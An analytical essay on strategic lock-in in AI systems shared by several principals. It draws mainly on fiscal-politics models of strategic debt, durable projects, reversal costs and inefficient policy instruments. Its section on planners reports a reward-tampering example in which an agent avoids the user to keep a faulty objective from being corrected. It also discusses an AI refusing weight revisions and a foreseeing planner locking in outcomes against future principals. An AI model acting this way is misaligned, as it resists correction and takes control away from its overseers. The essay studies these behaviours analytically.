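# Strategic lock-in by principals who expect to lose influence over a shared AI

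## Why a principal who will lose influence might bind a shared AI

Strategic lock-in is an action someone takes because it limits what their successors can do, and would not take if their own influence were secure. Economists have studied it since the late 1980s in governments that expect to lose office and so run up debts that the next government will have to service. The same motive can arise when several parties with different aims share one AI system and each party's influence over it may change. A party that has a lot of influence this year and expects to have less next year has a reason to take irreversible actions now.

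### A shared AI and its weights

A principal is a person, firm, state or group on whose behalf an AI acts. A shared AI is one system that acts for several principals with different aims. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give everyday examples such as office software that a whole team controls, household robots that answer to a family, and a security system that several companies or nations run together. They also consider a much larger case, in which two nations decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI jointly or race each other to build one. A shared AI differs from an arrangement in which each principal has its own agent and the agents negotiate, for which *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol. In that arrangement, no single system has to weigh one principal against another.

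Small shared AIs already exist. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models as assistants to several users at once, who had different ranks and sometimes made incompatible requests. Nearly all followed instructions less accurately when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for instance, dropped from 94.2% to 86.8%.

The usual way to write down the objective of a shared AI is a weighted sum. Each principal has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is for that principal. At time t the AI picks the action that maximises

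w₁(t)·U₁ + w₂(t)·U₂ + … + wₙ(t)·Uₙ

where Uᵢ is the utility of principal i and wᵢ(t) is that principal's weight: how much their interests count in the AI's choices at that time.

A good argument for this form is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis (2023) restates in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Suppose the principals and the AI all obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the AI is indifferent between two options whenever every principal is. Then the AI's objective must be a weighted sum of the principals' objectives. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Yang and colleagues treat them as priorities that somebody outside the system specifies, and whoever can specify a weight can usually change it later.

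The weights can change in many ways. The members of a cooperative might vote on them every spring. Partners in a joint venture might fix them for five years and then renegotiate. A new member might join, which shrinks everyone else's share, or the principals might revise their agreement because one of them now pays most of the bills. Weights can also shift without anyone deciding it, if the AI gives more weight to principals whose beliefs turn out to be accurate. Sometimes everyone knows the date and direction of the change well in advance. Before a close vote, a principal can only estimate how likely a change is. The principal with the most influence now is the incumbent, and the one with the most influence after the change is the successor.

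### Plans that do not survive

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best by today's aims but will not be followed later, because later choices serve other aims. Pitis illustrates this with procrastination. A person gets 0.5 from a day of play and 0.3 from a day of work, but discounts play by half for each day of delay and work by only a tenth. Working every day is then worth 3.00 in total, and playing every day is worth 1.00. The best plan, worth 3.20, is to play today and work every day from tomorrow onward. But when tomorrow comes, the same calculation favors playing that day and putting off work again, so the person plays every day and ends up with the plan worth 1.00.

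A shared AI can have this problem even if nobody changes the weights, provided its principals differ in patience. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, imagine Alice and Bob running a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and then bring each $6 million a year. Alice values next year's dollar at 67 cents and Bob values it at 33 cents. The plan with the highest combined value is to wait exactly two years and then expand. An AI that recalculated the plan every year would always decide to wait two more years, and would never expand. This happens because today's plan gives Alice's money two years out four times the weight of Bob's, since she discounts it less, while a new calculation two years later weights them equally again. To carry out the plan, the AI has to remember how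 long it has already waited.

Changing weights make the problem more direct because next year's AI then has a different objective. This year's AI can still affect later choices through the inherited state, which is whatever one period leaves for the next to work with. A government's inherited state includes debt, while a shared AI's could be money already spent, a finished building or a signed contract.

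The alternative to changing the inherited state would be a commitment, a promise about later action that the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break. Such commitments are hard to make. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) retells the two economists' example of land so exposed to storms that defending it would cost more than settling it is worth. The government would like to promise never to build defences, so that nobody moves there. But once people have moved there, building defences is the better course, and people move there because they can foresee this.

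The problem in that example comes from the settlers' expectations. The government's view of what is good for its citizens never changes. The Royal Swedish Academy distinguishes this from older research on saving, in which a person's preferences change over time. A shared AI with shifting weights fits the saving case because its objective changes, and its later choices change as a result.

An incumbent who cannot make a binding promise about next year's choices can still partly constrain them by changing what the next government inherits. Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, describes public debt as a commitment device in a game between current and future governments. The next government has to use some of its tax revenue to pay creditors, which leaves less for its own programmes.

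### Three things that look alike

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, own a building plot together, and a shared AI manages it. Ash has a weight of 0.7 this year and will have 0.3 next year, and Birch has the reverse. The plot has room for one building. Ash wants a warehouse, which is worth 10 to Ash if the AI builds it now and 12 if it waits until next year, when steel will be cheaper. Birch wants a laboratory, which is likewise worth 10 to Birch now or 12 next year. Neither firm gains anything from the other's building.

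If Ash were going to keep its weight of 0.7, it would wait, because the AI would build the warehouse next year and Ash would get 12. But the weights are about to flip, so if Ash waits, the AI will build a laboratory and Ash will get nothing. Ash's best option is therefore a hurried warehouse worth 10. This is strategic lock-in, and it is wasteful because the plot yields 10 when it could have yielded 12 to one firm or the other.

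Ash does not need to be sure of losing influence to prefer building now. If it has a probability p of keeping the upper hand, waiting is worth 12p on average, and Ash prefers to build now whenever p is below 5/6, as it is when the risk of losing influence is one in five.

Now suppose the price of steel is about to rise, so that the warehouse is worth 12 if built now and only 10 if built next year. Ash would build now whatever happened to the weights. The result is just as permanent and Birch is just as stuck, but Ash's choice is not strategic. Broader definitions of lock-in do not make this distinction. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, uses the word for any past choice that effectively puts the alternatives out of reach, which covers both warehouses. The two cases differ in what Ash would have done if its influence had been secure. Persson and Svensson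 (1989) use the same comparison in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, where, under certain conditions, a conservative government borrows more than it would have if it had expected to stay in power. This makes strategic lock-in hard to spot from outside, because an observer sees only the warehouse going up and has to work out what Ash would have done if it had expected to keep its influence.

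Ash could instead try to make its weight of 0.7 permanent, either by getting the AI to refuse the revision or by having the agreement rewritten. If that worked, Ash could wait for the cheap steel and collect 12, so it would prefer this to the hurried warehouse. Much of the writing on AI and "lock-in" is about attempts like this to keep a set of aims dominant indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people who gain power through AI may also be able to use AI to entrench their views, perhaps through very long-lasting binding commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI systems that would help build a successor only if it kept certain guarantees, and points out that the same technique could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

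Freezing the principals' weights is a substitute for strategic lock-in, because an incumbent that is certain to keep its weight has no successor to bind. A rule that only protects the handover of weights therefore leaves the motive for lock-in unchanged. Under such a rule, Ash can no longer stop the flip, so it builds the warehouse instead.

### Two routes to the warehouse

A principal's own actions can cause lock-in, even if the AI has no view about next year. Ash's managers know that the weights will flip, so they mark the warehouse as urgent, exaggerate its value to them, or use their votes while they still have them. Critch and Russell leave this kind of continuing control out of their model and identify it as future work, though they note that real principals usually stay involved. It is unclear how easily a principal could steer a present-day model this way. Yang and colleagues suggest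 that models trained with a single user in mind lack a rule for settling conflicts, so they may side with whoever words a request most assertively. However, their tests used priority rules that were fixed in advance, and nobody was about to lose influence.

The other route is through the AI's own planning and requires no action from anyone at Ash. The AI maximises 0.7 times Ash's utility plus 0.3 times Birch's. A foreseeing planner plans by its current aims but allows for its later self having different ones. It compares a warehouse now, worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, with a laboratory next year, worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, and builds the warehouse. A non-foreseeing planner plans as if its current aims will also guide its later choices. It expects a warehouse next year, worth 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so it waits. Next year its weights change and it builds the laboratory.

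One of the two routes leads to lock-in more often than the other. When the flip is uncertain, Ash wants to build now unless its chance of keeping the upper hand is above about 83%. The foreseeing planner will wait once that chance is above about 71%, because it places some value on Birch's laboratory and Ash places none. Between 71% and 83%, Ash would have to push for the warehouse, since the AI would not build it unprompted.

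The distinction between foreseeing and non-foreseeing planners comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an AI whose objective changes partway through a task. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its initial, faulty objective rewards it for bringing rocks to a goal area, and passing the user corrects the objective to diamonds. The best policy for a foreseeing planner is to avoid the user and collect rocks. A non-foreseeing planner does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Research on human choice similarly distinguishes "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own change of heart, from "naive" people, who do not.

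An agent that dodges the user is freezing its objective, which is different from strategic lock-in. Much of the safety work on this problem also concerns freezing the objective, including *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which looks for goals that give an AI no reason to preserve them against updates. If the user in the same grid blocked the agent's path, an agent that foresaw the correction could not prevent it, but it could still affect where the diamonds end up. The agent can push things but not pull them, so a diamond that it pushes into a far corner stays there, whatever the agent is later rewarded for.

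### Why the theory comes from governments

Most of the theory of strategic lock-in is about governments and public debt. Its two starting points are Persson and Svensson, and Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (1987). The comparison with a shared AI is reasonable because a government acts for citizens who want different things, and an election changes whose wishes count for most. Alesina and Tabellini assume that no government can dictate the next one's taxes or spending, and that it can influence them only through the debt it leaves. Ash is in much the same position because it has no say over next year's weights, only over whether the plot is still empty when they take effect.

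The same mathematics also applies to AI. Since Kydland and Prescott, economists have treated present and future policymakers as separate players in a game, even when they are the same government at two dates. Everitt and colleagues likewise model a foreseeing AI planner as a series of agents, one at each moment, each with its own objective. Governments also hold elections on known dates and publish their accounts, so economists can check whether incumbents who expect to lose behave as the models predict.

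## How debt ties a successor's hands

A government that inherits a debt can raise taxes to repay it or cut its own programmes, and will usually do some of both. An incumbent that thinks its successor's programmes waste money will count those cuts as an advantage of borrowing. When an incumbent borrows or saves to change what its successor does, economists call it strategic debt.

Both founding models were circulating by 1987, when the United States was running large peacetime deficits. Alesina and Tabellini open their working paper with a newspaper's remark that Ronald Reagan secretly loved the deficit because it "rigorously discourages any idea of spending another dime on social welfare". The models differ on who borrows because the two parties in Alesina and Tabellini's model disagree about what the government should spend money on, while those in Persson and Svensson's disagree about how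 much it should spend.

### What a government would borrow if it were sure of staying

Robert Barro's 1979 theory of tax smoothing is the usual benchmark for a government that is sure of staying in office. *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits* (Alesina and Perotti, 1994) explains the theory through a few simple cases. Taxes on wages discourage work, and the harm grows faster than the tax rate. If the harm is the square of the rate, for example, two years at 20% do 400 + 400 = 800 units of harm, while a year at 10% followed by a year at 30% does 100 + 900 = 1,000. Both schedules raise roughly the same revenue, so a planner who will be in office for both years keeps the rate steady.

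If spending is steady too, the budget balances every year. If a war breaks out, the planner raises taxes slightly and permanently, borrows during the war and runs surpluses afterwards. If spending rises permanently, the planner raises taxes at once and borrows nothing.

Deficit bias means borrowing more than this planner would, and it can be hard to recognise. Barro argued that even the American deficits of the 1980s might fit the benchmark. If people expected a temporary arms build-up to win the Cold War and then let military spending fall below its 1980 level, a planner would have cut taxes and borrowed during the build-up. Alesina and Perotti are not convinced, because almost any deficit looks sensible if one is free to assume what people expected at the time.

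Alesina and Tabellini leave wars and recessions out of their model. A planner who starts with no debt and is certain of staying in office therefore never borrows, so any debt in the model comes from politics.

For debt to constrain successors, they must also repay it. Tabellini and Alesina (1988), in *Voting on the Budget Deficit*, point out that it is strange to assume today's majority can make tomorrow's majority repay debt when it cannot hold that majority to any spending plan. They think rich countries had worked roughly this way in recent decades, and suggest that one reason is that the citizens who own the bonds would fight a default. If successors could default with little consequence, debt would not constrain them much, and few people would lend to the government.

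### Disagreeing about how much to spend

In Persson and Svensson's model, the incumbent is a conservative government that wants little public spending and knows for certain that a government wanting more will replace it. World markets set the interest rate, so the country's borrowing does not affect the rate. The government's only source of revenue is a tax that distorts people's choices.

The conservative government can cut taxes and leave a debt, so its successor has to raise extra taxes to pay the creditors. Since the harm from taxes grows faster than the tax rate, the debt increases the harm done by funding each programme. The successor therefore spends less on programmes than it would have if it had inherited a balanced budget.

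A high-spending incumbent that expects a thrifty successor has the opposite incentive. It can collect more tax than it needs and leave the surplus behind. The successor can then pay for programmes without raising taxes much, so it spends more than it otherwise would.

In both cases the incumbent accepts uneven taxes over time in order to influence its successor. Whether this is worth it depends on what Persson and Svensson call stubbornness. Pettersson Lidbom describes a stubborn government as one that cares more about reaching its preferred level of spending than about the harm from uneven taxes. In Persson and Svensson's model, the conservative government borrows extra if it is more stubborn than its successor.

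A small example, which is not from their paper, shows why the comparison with the successor matters. There are two years and no interest. The government spends an amount G in the second year and pays for it with taxes T₁ in the first year and T₂ in the second, so G = T₁ + T₂. Everything it collects in the first year is saved for the second, and saving less has the same effect as borrowing more. Each party tries to make this total as small as possible:

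T₁² + T₂² + s·(G − target)²

The first two terms are the harm from taxes. The last term is how much the party dislikes missing its spending target, and s is the party's stubbornness.

If a conservative party with a target of 60 and s = 1 governed in both years, it would collect 20 each year and spend 40, stopping short of its target because taxes do harm. A liberal party with a target of 120 and s = 1 would collect 40 each year and spend 80. If the conservatives govern in the first year and the liberals in the second, the liberals' best choice is T₂ = (120 − T₁)/2. For every 2 less that the conservatives collect in the first year, the liberals raise taxes by 1 and cut spending by 1.

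When both parties are equally stubborn, the conservatives save exactly 20, the same as if they were staying in office, because two motives cancel. They want to save less so that the liberals will spend less. But they also know the liberals will tax heavily next year, and taxing more now would spread taxes more evenly across the two years.

More stubborn conservatives, with s = 4 and a target of 45, would still collect 20 a year and spend 40 if they governed in both years. But when they expect the same liberal successor as before, they collect nothing in the first year. The liberals then have to raise all the money, and they spend 60.

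| Governs first | Governs second | First-year taxes if the first party were staying | First-year taxes when it knows it will be replaced | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, s = 1 | Liberals, s = 1 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Conservatives, s = 4 | Liberals, s = 1 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Liberals, s = 4 | Conservatives, s = 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Liberals, s = 1 | Conservatives, s = 4 | 40 | 27 | 41 |

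(The liberals with s = 4 have a target of 90, which keeps their ideal at 80.)

Spending is between 40 and 80 in every row. Persson and Svensson prove the same for their model: public spending falls between the levels the two governments would choose if each were in power throughout. The incumbent can influence spending only through the successor's decision. A liberal government with less money gives up some of its programmes and raises taxes to keep the rest, so it still spends more than a conservative one would. The conservatives could push spending down further by leaving even less money, but at some point the extra harm from uneven taxes outweighs the gain.

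In the third row, the high-spending incumbent saves. Stubborn liberals collect 60 in the first year, 50% more than they would if they were staying in office. Their conservative successors then spend 60 and need no taxes.

The liberals in the last row also expect to lose to a party that wants less spending, yet they save less than they would if they were staying in office. Their successors are very stubborn conservatives, who use 4 of every extra 5 they inherit to cut taxes and only 1 to increase spending. The liberals therefore have little reason to save, because most of the benefit would go to next year's taxpayers.

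*The Political Economy of Government Debt* (Alesina and Passalacqua, 2015) summarises the model more simply, with the right leaving a deficit and the left a surplus. In this example, the same two parties can never follow that pattern. Both leave less than they would if they were staying when the conservatives are the more stubborn party, and more when the liberals are.

### Disagreeing about what to spend on

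In Alesina and Tabellini's model, two parties, D and R, agree about taxes and everything in private life but disagree about two public goods. In the simplest version, D values only one of these goods, g, which could be defence, and R values only the other, f, which could be welfare. D wins each election with probability P, and R with probability 1 − P. The government pays for the goods with a tax on wages.

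If the amount borrowed in a term is already fixed, both parties choose the same tax rate and the same amount of spending, but D spends it all on g and R spends it all on f. A citizen's private consumption and leisure are therefore the same whoever wins, so if R wins, D loses only its public good.

Let Rᵉ(b, b′) be how well a party does over a term in office when it inherits debt b and leaves debt b′ (the e stands for "elected"). Let Rᴺ(b, b′) be how well it does when out of office. Then Rᴺ = Rᵉ − h(g), where h(g) is the value the party would have got from its own public good.

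Now suppose there are two terms and D is in office for the first. It inherits debt b₀ and chooses how much debt b₁ to leave. Whoever governs in the second term has to repay everything, so the debt at the end is 0. D chooses b₁ to maximise

Rᵉ(b₀, b₁) + δ·[P·Rᵉ(b₁, 0) + (1 − P)·Rᴺ(b₁, 0)]

where δ is how much D values the next term compared with this one. At the best choice, borrowing slightly more would bring a benefit now that exactly equals its expected cost later:

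∂Rᵉ(b₀, b₁)/∂b₁ = −δ·[P·∂Rᵉ(b₁, 0)/∂b₁ + (1 − P)·∂Rᴺ(b₁, 0)/∂b₁]

The left side is the benefit, which comes from having more to spend in this term. The right side is easier to understand after replacing Rᴺ with Rᵉ − h(g). It then becomes

δ·[full cost of the debt − (1 − P)·value of the public good lost to repayment]

where the full cost is what D would bear if it were certain to win again. D deducts the lost public good whenever it expects to be out of office, because in that case the good being cut is R's. The smaller P is, the bigger the deduction and the cheaper debt looks to D. The benefit on the left does not depend on P at all. So when P falls, D borrows more. If P = 1 there is no deduction, and D balances the budget as the planner would.

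Alesina and Tabellini also show that a party out of office is better off when the government has inherited more debt. To repay the debt, the government spends less on a good that this party does not value, and citizens have more private consumption and leisure.

A simpler example shows how large the effect can be. It is not from Alesina and Tabellini's paper, and it leaves out taxes, interest and discounting. The government has an income of 1 in each term. D spends 1 + b in the first term, and whoever governs next has 1 − b. D gets √x from spending x on its own good and nothing from the other one, so it maximises

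√(1 + b) + P·√(1 − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives √(1 − b) = P·√(1 + b), and squaring both sides gives b = (1 − P²)/(1 + P²).

| D's chance of re-election, P | Borrowing, b | Left for the next term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If D has an even chance of re-election, it spends 1.6 now and leaves its successor 0.4, a quarter as much. Even a government with a 90% chance of re-election borrows a tenth of the next term's income.

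Such borrowing leaves both parties worse off on average. Suppose each party has an even chance of governing in each term. If nobody borrows, each expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 over the two terms. If whoever governs first borrows 0.6, each expects only 0.5 × √1.6 + 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.95. Both would vote for a balanced-budget rule before the first election, but the winner would then want an exemption.

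This can happen even when voters fully understand the consequences of debt. The economists James Buchanan and Richard Wagner had earlier explained deficits by arguing that voters underestimate the taxes that will eventually follow. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, voters don't make this mistake. They know that both parties will tax and spend the same total amount next term, so each votes for the party that will supply the good they prefer. Because the size of the debt does not change anyone's vote, D borrows to benefit its own supporters rather than to win the election.

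Governments do not normally have to repay all their debt by a fixed date, so Alesina and Tabellini also study a version of their model with no end date, in which governments only have to keep paying interest. They can solve it only when the two parties have nearly equal chances of winning and each government's choice depends only on the debt it inherits. The second condition excludes, for example, a deal in which each party limits its borrowing as long as the other does. Under some technical conditions, debt settles at a positive level, and a party with a better chance of winning chooses a lower level. If one party is somewhat more likely to win, the two aim for different levels, and debt should change direction whenever a new party takes office.

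The published version, Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), has the same main result. Debt is higher than a planner would choose, and higher still when the parties disagree more or the incumbent is less likely to be reelected.

### When both parties value both goods

That result depends on each party caring about only one good. In reality, a party that favours defence usually wants some welfare spending too. Near the end of the 1987 paper, Alesina and Tabellini find that if both parties value both goods, and no law or practical need forces either party to provide a minimum amount, D may borrow, balance the budget or save.

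In the earlier example with P = 0.5, D now puts a weight of 0.8 on its favourite good and 0.2 on the other, while R does the reverse. The result depends on the curvature of the utility function, meaning how quickly extra spending on a good loses its value. The table lists three common functions, and its third column compares how much D would value an extra dollar of next term's budget under R with how much it would value the same dollar under D.

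| Utility from each good | Share of the budget that a party gives its favourite good | Value to D of an extra dollar under R, if the same dollar under D is worth 1 | D's borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 94% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| log x | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| −1/x | 67% | 1.5 | −0.06 |

With the square root, D borrows about 0.30, half as much as when it cared about only one good. With the logarithm it borrows nothing, and with −1/x it runs a small surplus.

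Logarithmic utility is the easiest case to check by hand. Under R, only 20 cents of an extra dollar go to D's favourite good, but that good is so scarce that D values each of those cents at 4, for a total of 0.8. The other 80 cents go to R's favourite, which is plentiful, so D values each of them at only 0.25, which adds 0.2. The total is 1, exactly what the dollar would be worth to D under its own government. D therefore has no reason to move money from next term to this one, however likely it is to lose.

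With utility −1/x, having too little of a good hurts much more. R spends a third of any extra money on D's favourite good, and D values that third so highly that it would rather leave an extra dollar for R to spend than spend it itself. So D saves, even though R will spend most of the savings on a good D cares little about.

Tabellini and Alesina describe two forces that pull in opposite directions. The first is insurance. D expects to be worse off if R governs, and can soften this by leaving more money. The second favors borrowing. When R has less to spend, it buys the two goods in more equal amounts, which is closer to what D would like. Tabellini and Alesina call disagreement about the mix a luxury good because it grows with the budget, so borrowing reduces it.

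They also work out when each force is stronger. Let u be the utility function and R(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x) its absolute risk aversion, a standard measure of curvature. The incumbent runs a deficit if u′(x)/R(x) rises with x, balances the budget if it is constant, and runs a surplus if it falls. For the three functions in the table, this ratio is √x, 1 and 1/(2x), which matches the borrowing in the last column. The condition for a deficit can also be written as u‴ > 2(u″)²/u′, so it depends on the third derivative, which is hard to understand intuitively.

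Tabellini and Alesina write that the condition holds for every function in the large, standard HARA family whose absolute risk aversion falls as spending rises. This is wrong, since log x and −1/x both fit that description and neither meets the condition. Alesina and Passalacqua call the condition weak, which also seems too generous. For functions of the form x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more curvature, the incumbent runs a deficit only if γ is below 1. (The logarithm is the case γ = 1, and −1/x is γ = 2.) Economists who model household spending often use values of 1 or higher. The values for public goods may well be different, but assuming a deficit bias would require evidence that they are below 1.

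Polarisation makes the bias bigger in whichever direction it already goes, so more polarised parties do not always borrow more. With the square root, D borrows 0.04 when its weights are 0.6 and 0.4, 0.30 when they are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.46 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. With −1/x, D runs a surplus, which grows from 0.06 to 0.13 when the weights move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1.

Deficits are probably still the more common result, because governments often cannot cut a programme below some minimum. Soldiers need paying, for example, and pensioners have legal rights. Suppose each good has a minimum high enough that each party provides only that much of the good it likes less. When R has to repay debt, it cannot cut D's favourite good any further, so it has to cut its own favourite instead. D then has much less reason to avoid borrowing. In the −1/x example, with a minimum of 0.4 for each good,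 D borrows about 0.07 instead of running a surplus of 0.06.

Polarisation also makes a given floor more likely to bind, because the further apart the parties are, the less each would choose to spend on the other's favourite good. This is why Alesina and Tabellini conclude that greater polarisation makes a deficit more likely, even though they allow for surpluses.

The floor can also lead to deficits when a government should be saving. Suppose everyone expects the minimum level of spending to rise in a few years, perhaps because the population is ageing. A planner would save in advance to avoid a jump in taxes later. But an incumbent who may lose office has a reason to borrow, because it can see that future governments, constrained by their floors, will have to repay the debt by cutting the programmes they like best.

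The same logic works without parties. In Tabellini and Alesina's version, citizens vote directly on the budget and the median voter decides, without knowing what the next median voter will want. A change in turnout hardly moves the median when most citizens have similar views, but it can move it far when they are split into two camps with few people in between, so today's majority has more to fear from the next one. If the next median voter is sure to want only one of the two goods, today's majority always borrows, whether or not the curvature condition holds.

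### Where the predictions agree and differ

In both models, the incumbent acts more strategically when the parties disagree more and when the incumbent is more likely to lose, as Pettersson Lidbom notes. This holds whether the incumbent is borrowing or saving.

The models differ most clearly about high-spending incumbents. The table below uses the standard version of each model. In Persson and Svensson's, the incumbent is the more stubborn party, and in Alesina and Tabellini's, each party cares about only one good.

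| | Persson and Svensson | Alesina and Tabellini |
|---|---|---|
| The parties disagree about | how much to spend | what to spend it on |
| A low-spending incumbent who expects to lose | borrows | borrows |
| A high-spending incumbent who expects to lose | saves | borrows |
| Borrowing mainly pays for | lower taxes now | more of the incumbent's own programmes |
| Over many changes of government | no general deficit bias | too much debt |

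Right-wing governments that borrow before losing are therefore not much help in choosing between the models. Left-wing governments are more informative, and Pettersson Lidbom compares the behavior of both kinds in Swedish municipalities.

Even that comparison depends on the standard versions being right. If both parties save when they expect to lose, a version of Alesina and Tabellini's model with both goods valued, no binding floor and strong curvature could explain it. If both parties borrow, the usual version of their model could explain it, but so could a disagreement about the level of spending in which the conservatives are the more stubborn side, as in the last row of the tax example.

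## Other ways to bind a successor

Debt leaves a successor with less money, but the successor still decides what to spend it on. An incumbent that wants to protect a particular programme can use more precise tools, such as building something that will outlast its time in office or burying a rule under so many others that removing it takes years. Economists have modelled several of these tools. Surprisingly, in some of the models an incumbent that expects to lose moderates its policy or chooses the one that will be easiest to undo.

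### Building things that last

*Politics and the choice of durability* (Glazer, 1989) showed that a government will favour durable projects when it is unsure whether the next government will support a programme. A small example, not from the paper, shows when durability is worth paying extra for.

Suppose an island needs a link to the mainland. A ferry costs 4 per term, while a bridge costs 10 and lasts two terms. Either link is worth 10 per term to the incumbent's supporters, who also pay for it. Over two terms, their net benefit is 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 from the ferry and 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 from the bridge, so an incumbent who is sure of staying in office runs the ferry.

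Now suppose the next government will keep the ferry with probability p. The ferry is then worth 6 + 6p on average. The bridge is still worth 10, because it will be standing whoever governs, so the incumbent builds it if p is below 2/3. In general, the incumbent chooses the durable project if

extra cost of durability < (1 − p) × net value of the programme next term

In the example, the extra cost is 10 − 8 = 2 and the net value is 6.

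Here p is the chance that the programme survives, which can be high even if the incumbent is certain to lose. If both parties liked the ferry, there would be no reason to build the bridge. The bridge also has to last without the successor's help. A hostile government could let it rust if it needed expensive repairs every term, or sell it for scrap if the steel were valuable.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, borrowing only buys the incumbent more of its favourite good this term. A durable project such as a bridge also provides that good next term, so it works like savings that the successor cannot redirect. Ash's hurried warehouse is one such project.

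### Policies that are costly to reverse

A successor may be free to reverse a policy but find it hard, because people have made investments that depend on the policy and groups that benefit from it will resist. *Electoral competition with costly policy changes* (Gersbach, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) finds that this difficulty leads an incumbent to moderate its policy rather than push it as far as possible in its own direction before it loses office.

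In their model, policy is a number between 0 and 1. Party L's favourite is μL, party R's is μR = 1 − μL, and the median voter's is 1/2. In each period the voter elects a party, which then sets the policy. With probability λ, the party in office then suffers something like a scandal or a recession that makes it lose the next election. The parties and the voter lose utility equal to the square of the distance between the policy and their own favourite, plus c for every unit the policy has moved since the last period. The parties look ahead and value the next period at ψ times the current one, while the voter considers only the current period.

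Suppose R has just taken over from L and is moving policy i to the right. Moving slightly further brings R a benefit of 2(μR − i) per unit and costs c per unit now. If R then loses office, L will undo the extra movement and everyone will pay c again, including R. If R stays in office, it has at least saved itself from having to make the same move next period. The net cost per unit is therefore

c·[1 + ψλ − ψ(1 − λ)] = c·[1 + ψ(2λ − 1)]

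R stops where the benefit equals this cost, at a distance of (c/2)·[1 + ψ(2λ − 1)] from its favourite policy. The result holds if c is below (μR − μL)/(1 + ψ), meaning the cost of changing policy is small enough relative to the distance between the parties.

If R's favourite is 0.9, c = 0.2 and ψ = 0.9, then R chooses the following policies:

| Chance that R loses office each period, λ | Policy R chooses |
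|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |

R becomes more moderate as its chance of losing rises, and it would gain nothing by trying to bind L. With λ = 0.5, L will move policy to 0.20 whether it inherits 0.80 or 0.90. If R moved policy further right, it would only increase the loss from moving it back.

The voter's loss from policy change also helps R stay in office. If policy is at 0.80, re-electing R gives the voter a loss of 0.3² = 0.09. Electing L, which would move policy to 0.20, gives the same loss of 0.09 plus 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the change. The voter therefore keeps R until there is a scandal or recession.

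These results assume that a bigger change costs more. A fixed cost, such as a penalty for leaving a contract, would let R bind L. In an example that is not from the paper, suppose R can set policy freely this term, L is certain to govern next term, and any change L makes will cost everyone 0.36. R's favourite policy is 0.9 and L's is 0.1. L will leave any policy up to 0.7 in place, because (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.36. R's best choice is therefore 0.7, which costs it 0.04 in each term. If R chose 0.9, L would move policy to 0.1, and R would lose 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. R would have chosen 0.9 if it had expected to stay in power, so choosing 0.7 is strategic lock-in, although an observer could easily mistake it for a compromise.

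Reversal costs can also lead to extreme policies. *Electoral Competition with Costly Policy Changes* (Gersbach, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, describes two models in which this happens. In one, by Glazer and co-authors, the challenger is committed to its position and reform is disproportionately expensive. In the other, by Gersbach and Tejada, the incumbent is better than the challenger at carrying out changes. But in both models the incumbent goes to an extreme to win re-election rather than to bind a successor.

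### Choosing a worse tool

Most economists would rather tax pollution than set quotas or technical standards, because a tax achieves the same reduction more cheaply. Governments often choose quotas anyway. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) suggests this may be because inefficient policies are easier to repeal.

Their model has two parties, L and R, who must both consent to any change of policy. The following numbers satisfy the paper's conditions but are not taken from it. Controlling pollution is worth 68 to each party in normal times and 10 in a recession. A pollution tax costs L 6 and R 50. Quotas cost each party 6 more than the tax, so both always prefer the tax to the quotas. This term is normal, and the next is equally likely to be normal or a recession. Next term, a coin toss decides which party proposes a policy, and the other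 can only accept or reject it.

R can block the tax today, but once the tax is in place, L can block its repeal. L would do so in a recession because it would still gain 10 − 6 = 4 from the tax. If R agreed to the tax, it would gain 68 − 50 = 18 this term but have an even chance of losing 40 next term. That is an average loss of 2 overall, so R refuses.

With quotas, R gains only 12 this term. But quotas cost L 12, so in a recession L would also be better off with no policy. If R makes the proposal, the parties abolish the quotas. If L makes it, they replace the quotas with the tax, and R loses 40. R now has a one in four chance of that loss, which reduces its average gain to 2. L gains 56 this term, so both parties accept the quotas.

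The general condition is

δ·r·m·(w − B) + e ≤ G − w < δ·r·(w − B)

where G and B are the benefits of the policy in good and bad times, w is what the tax costs R, e is the extra cost of quotas to R, r is the chance of a recession, m is the chance that L makes the proposal, and δ is how much the parties value next term. The right-hand inequality means that R rejects the tax, and the left-hand one means that it accepts quotas. In the example, the three quantities are 16, 18 and 20.

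R and Ash both expect to lose influence, R over the policy and Ash over the building plot. Unlike Ash, R insists on something reversible, because it is being asked to approve a policy it may later regret, while Ash is choosing a project it will always want.

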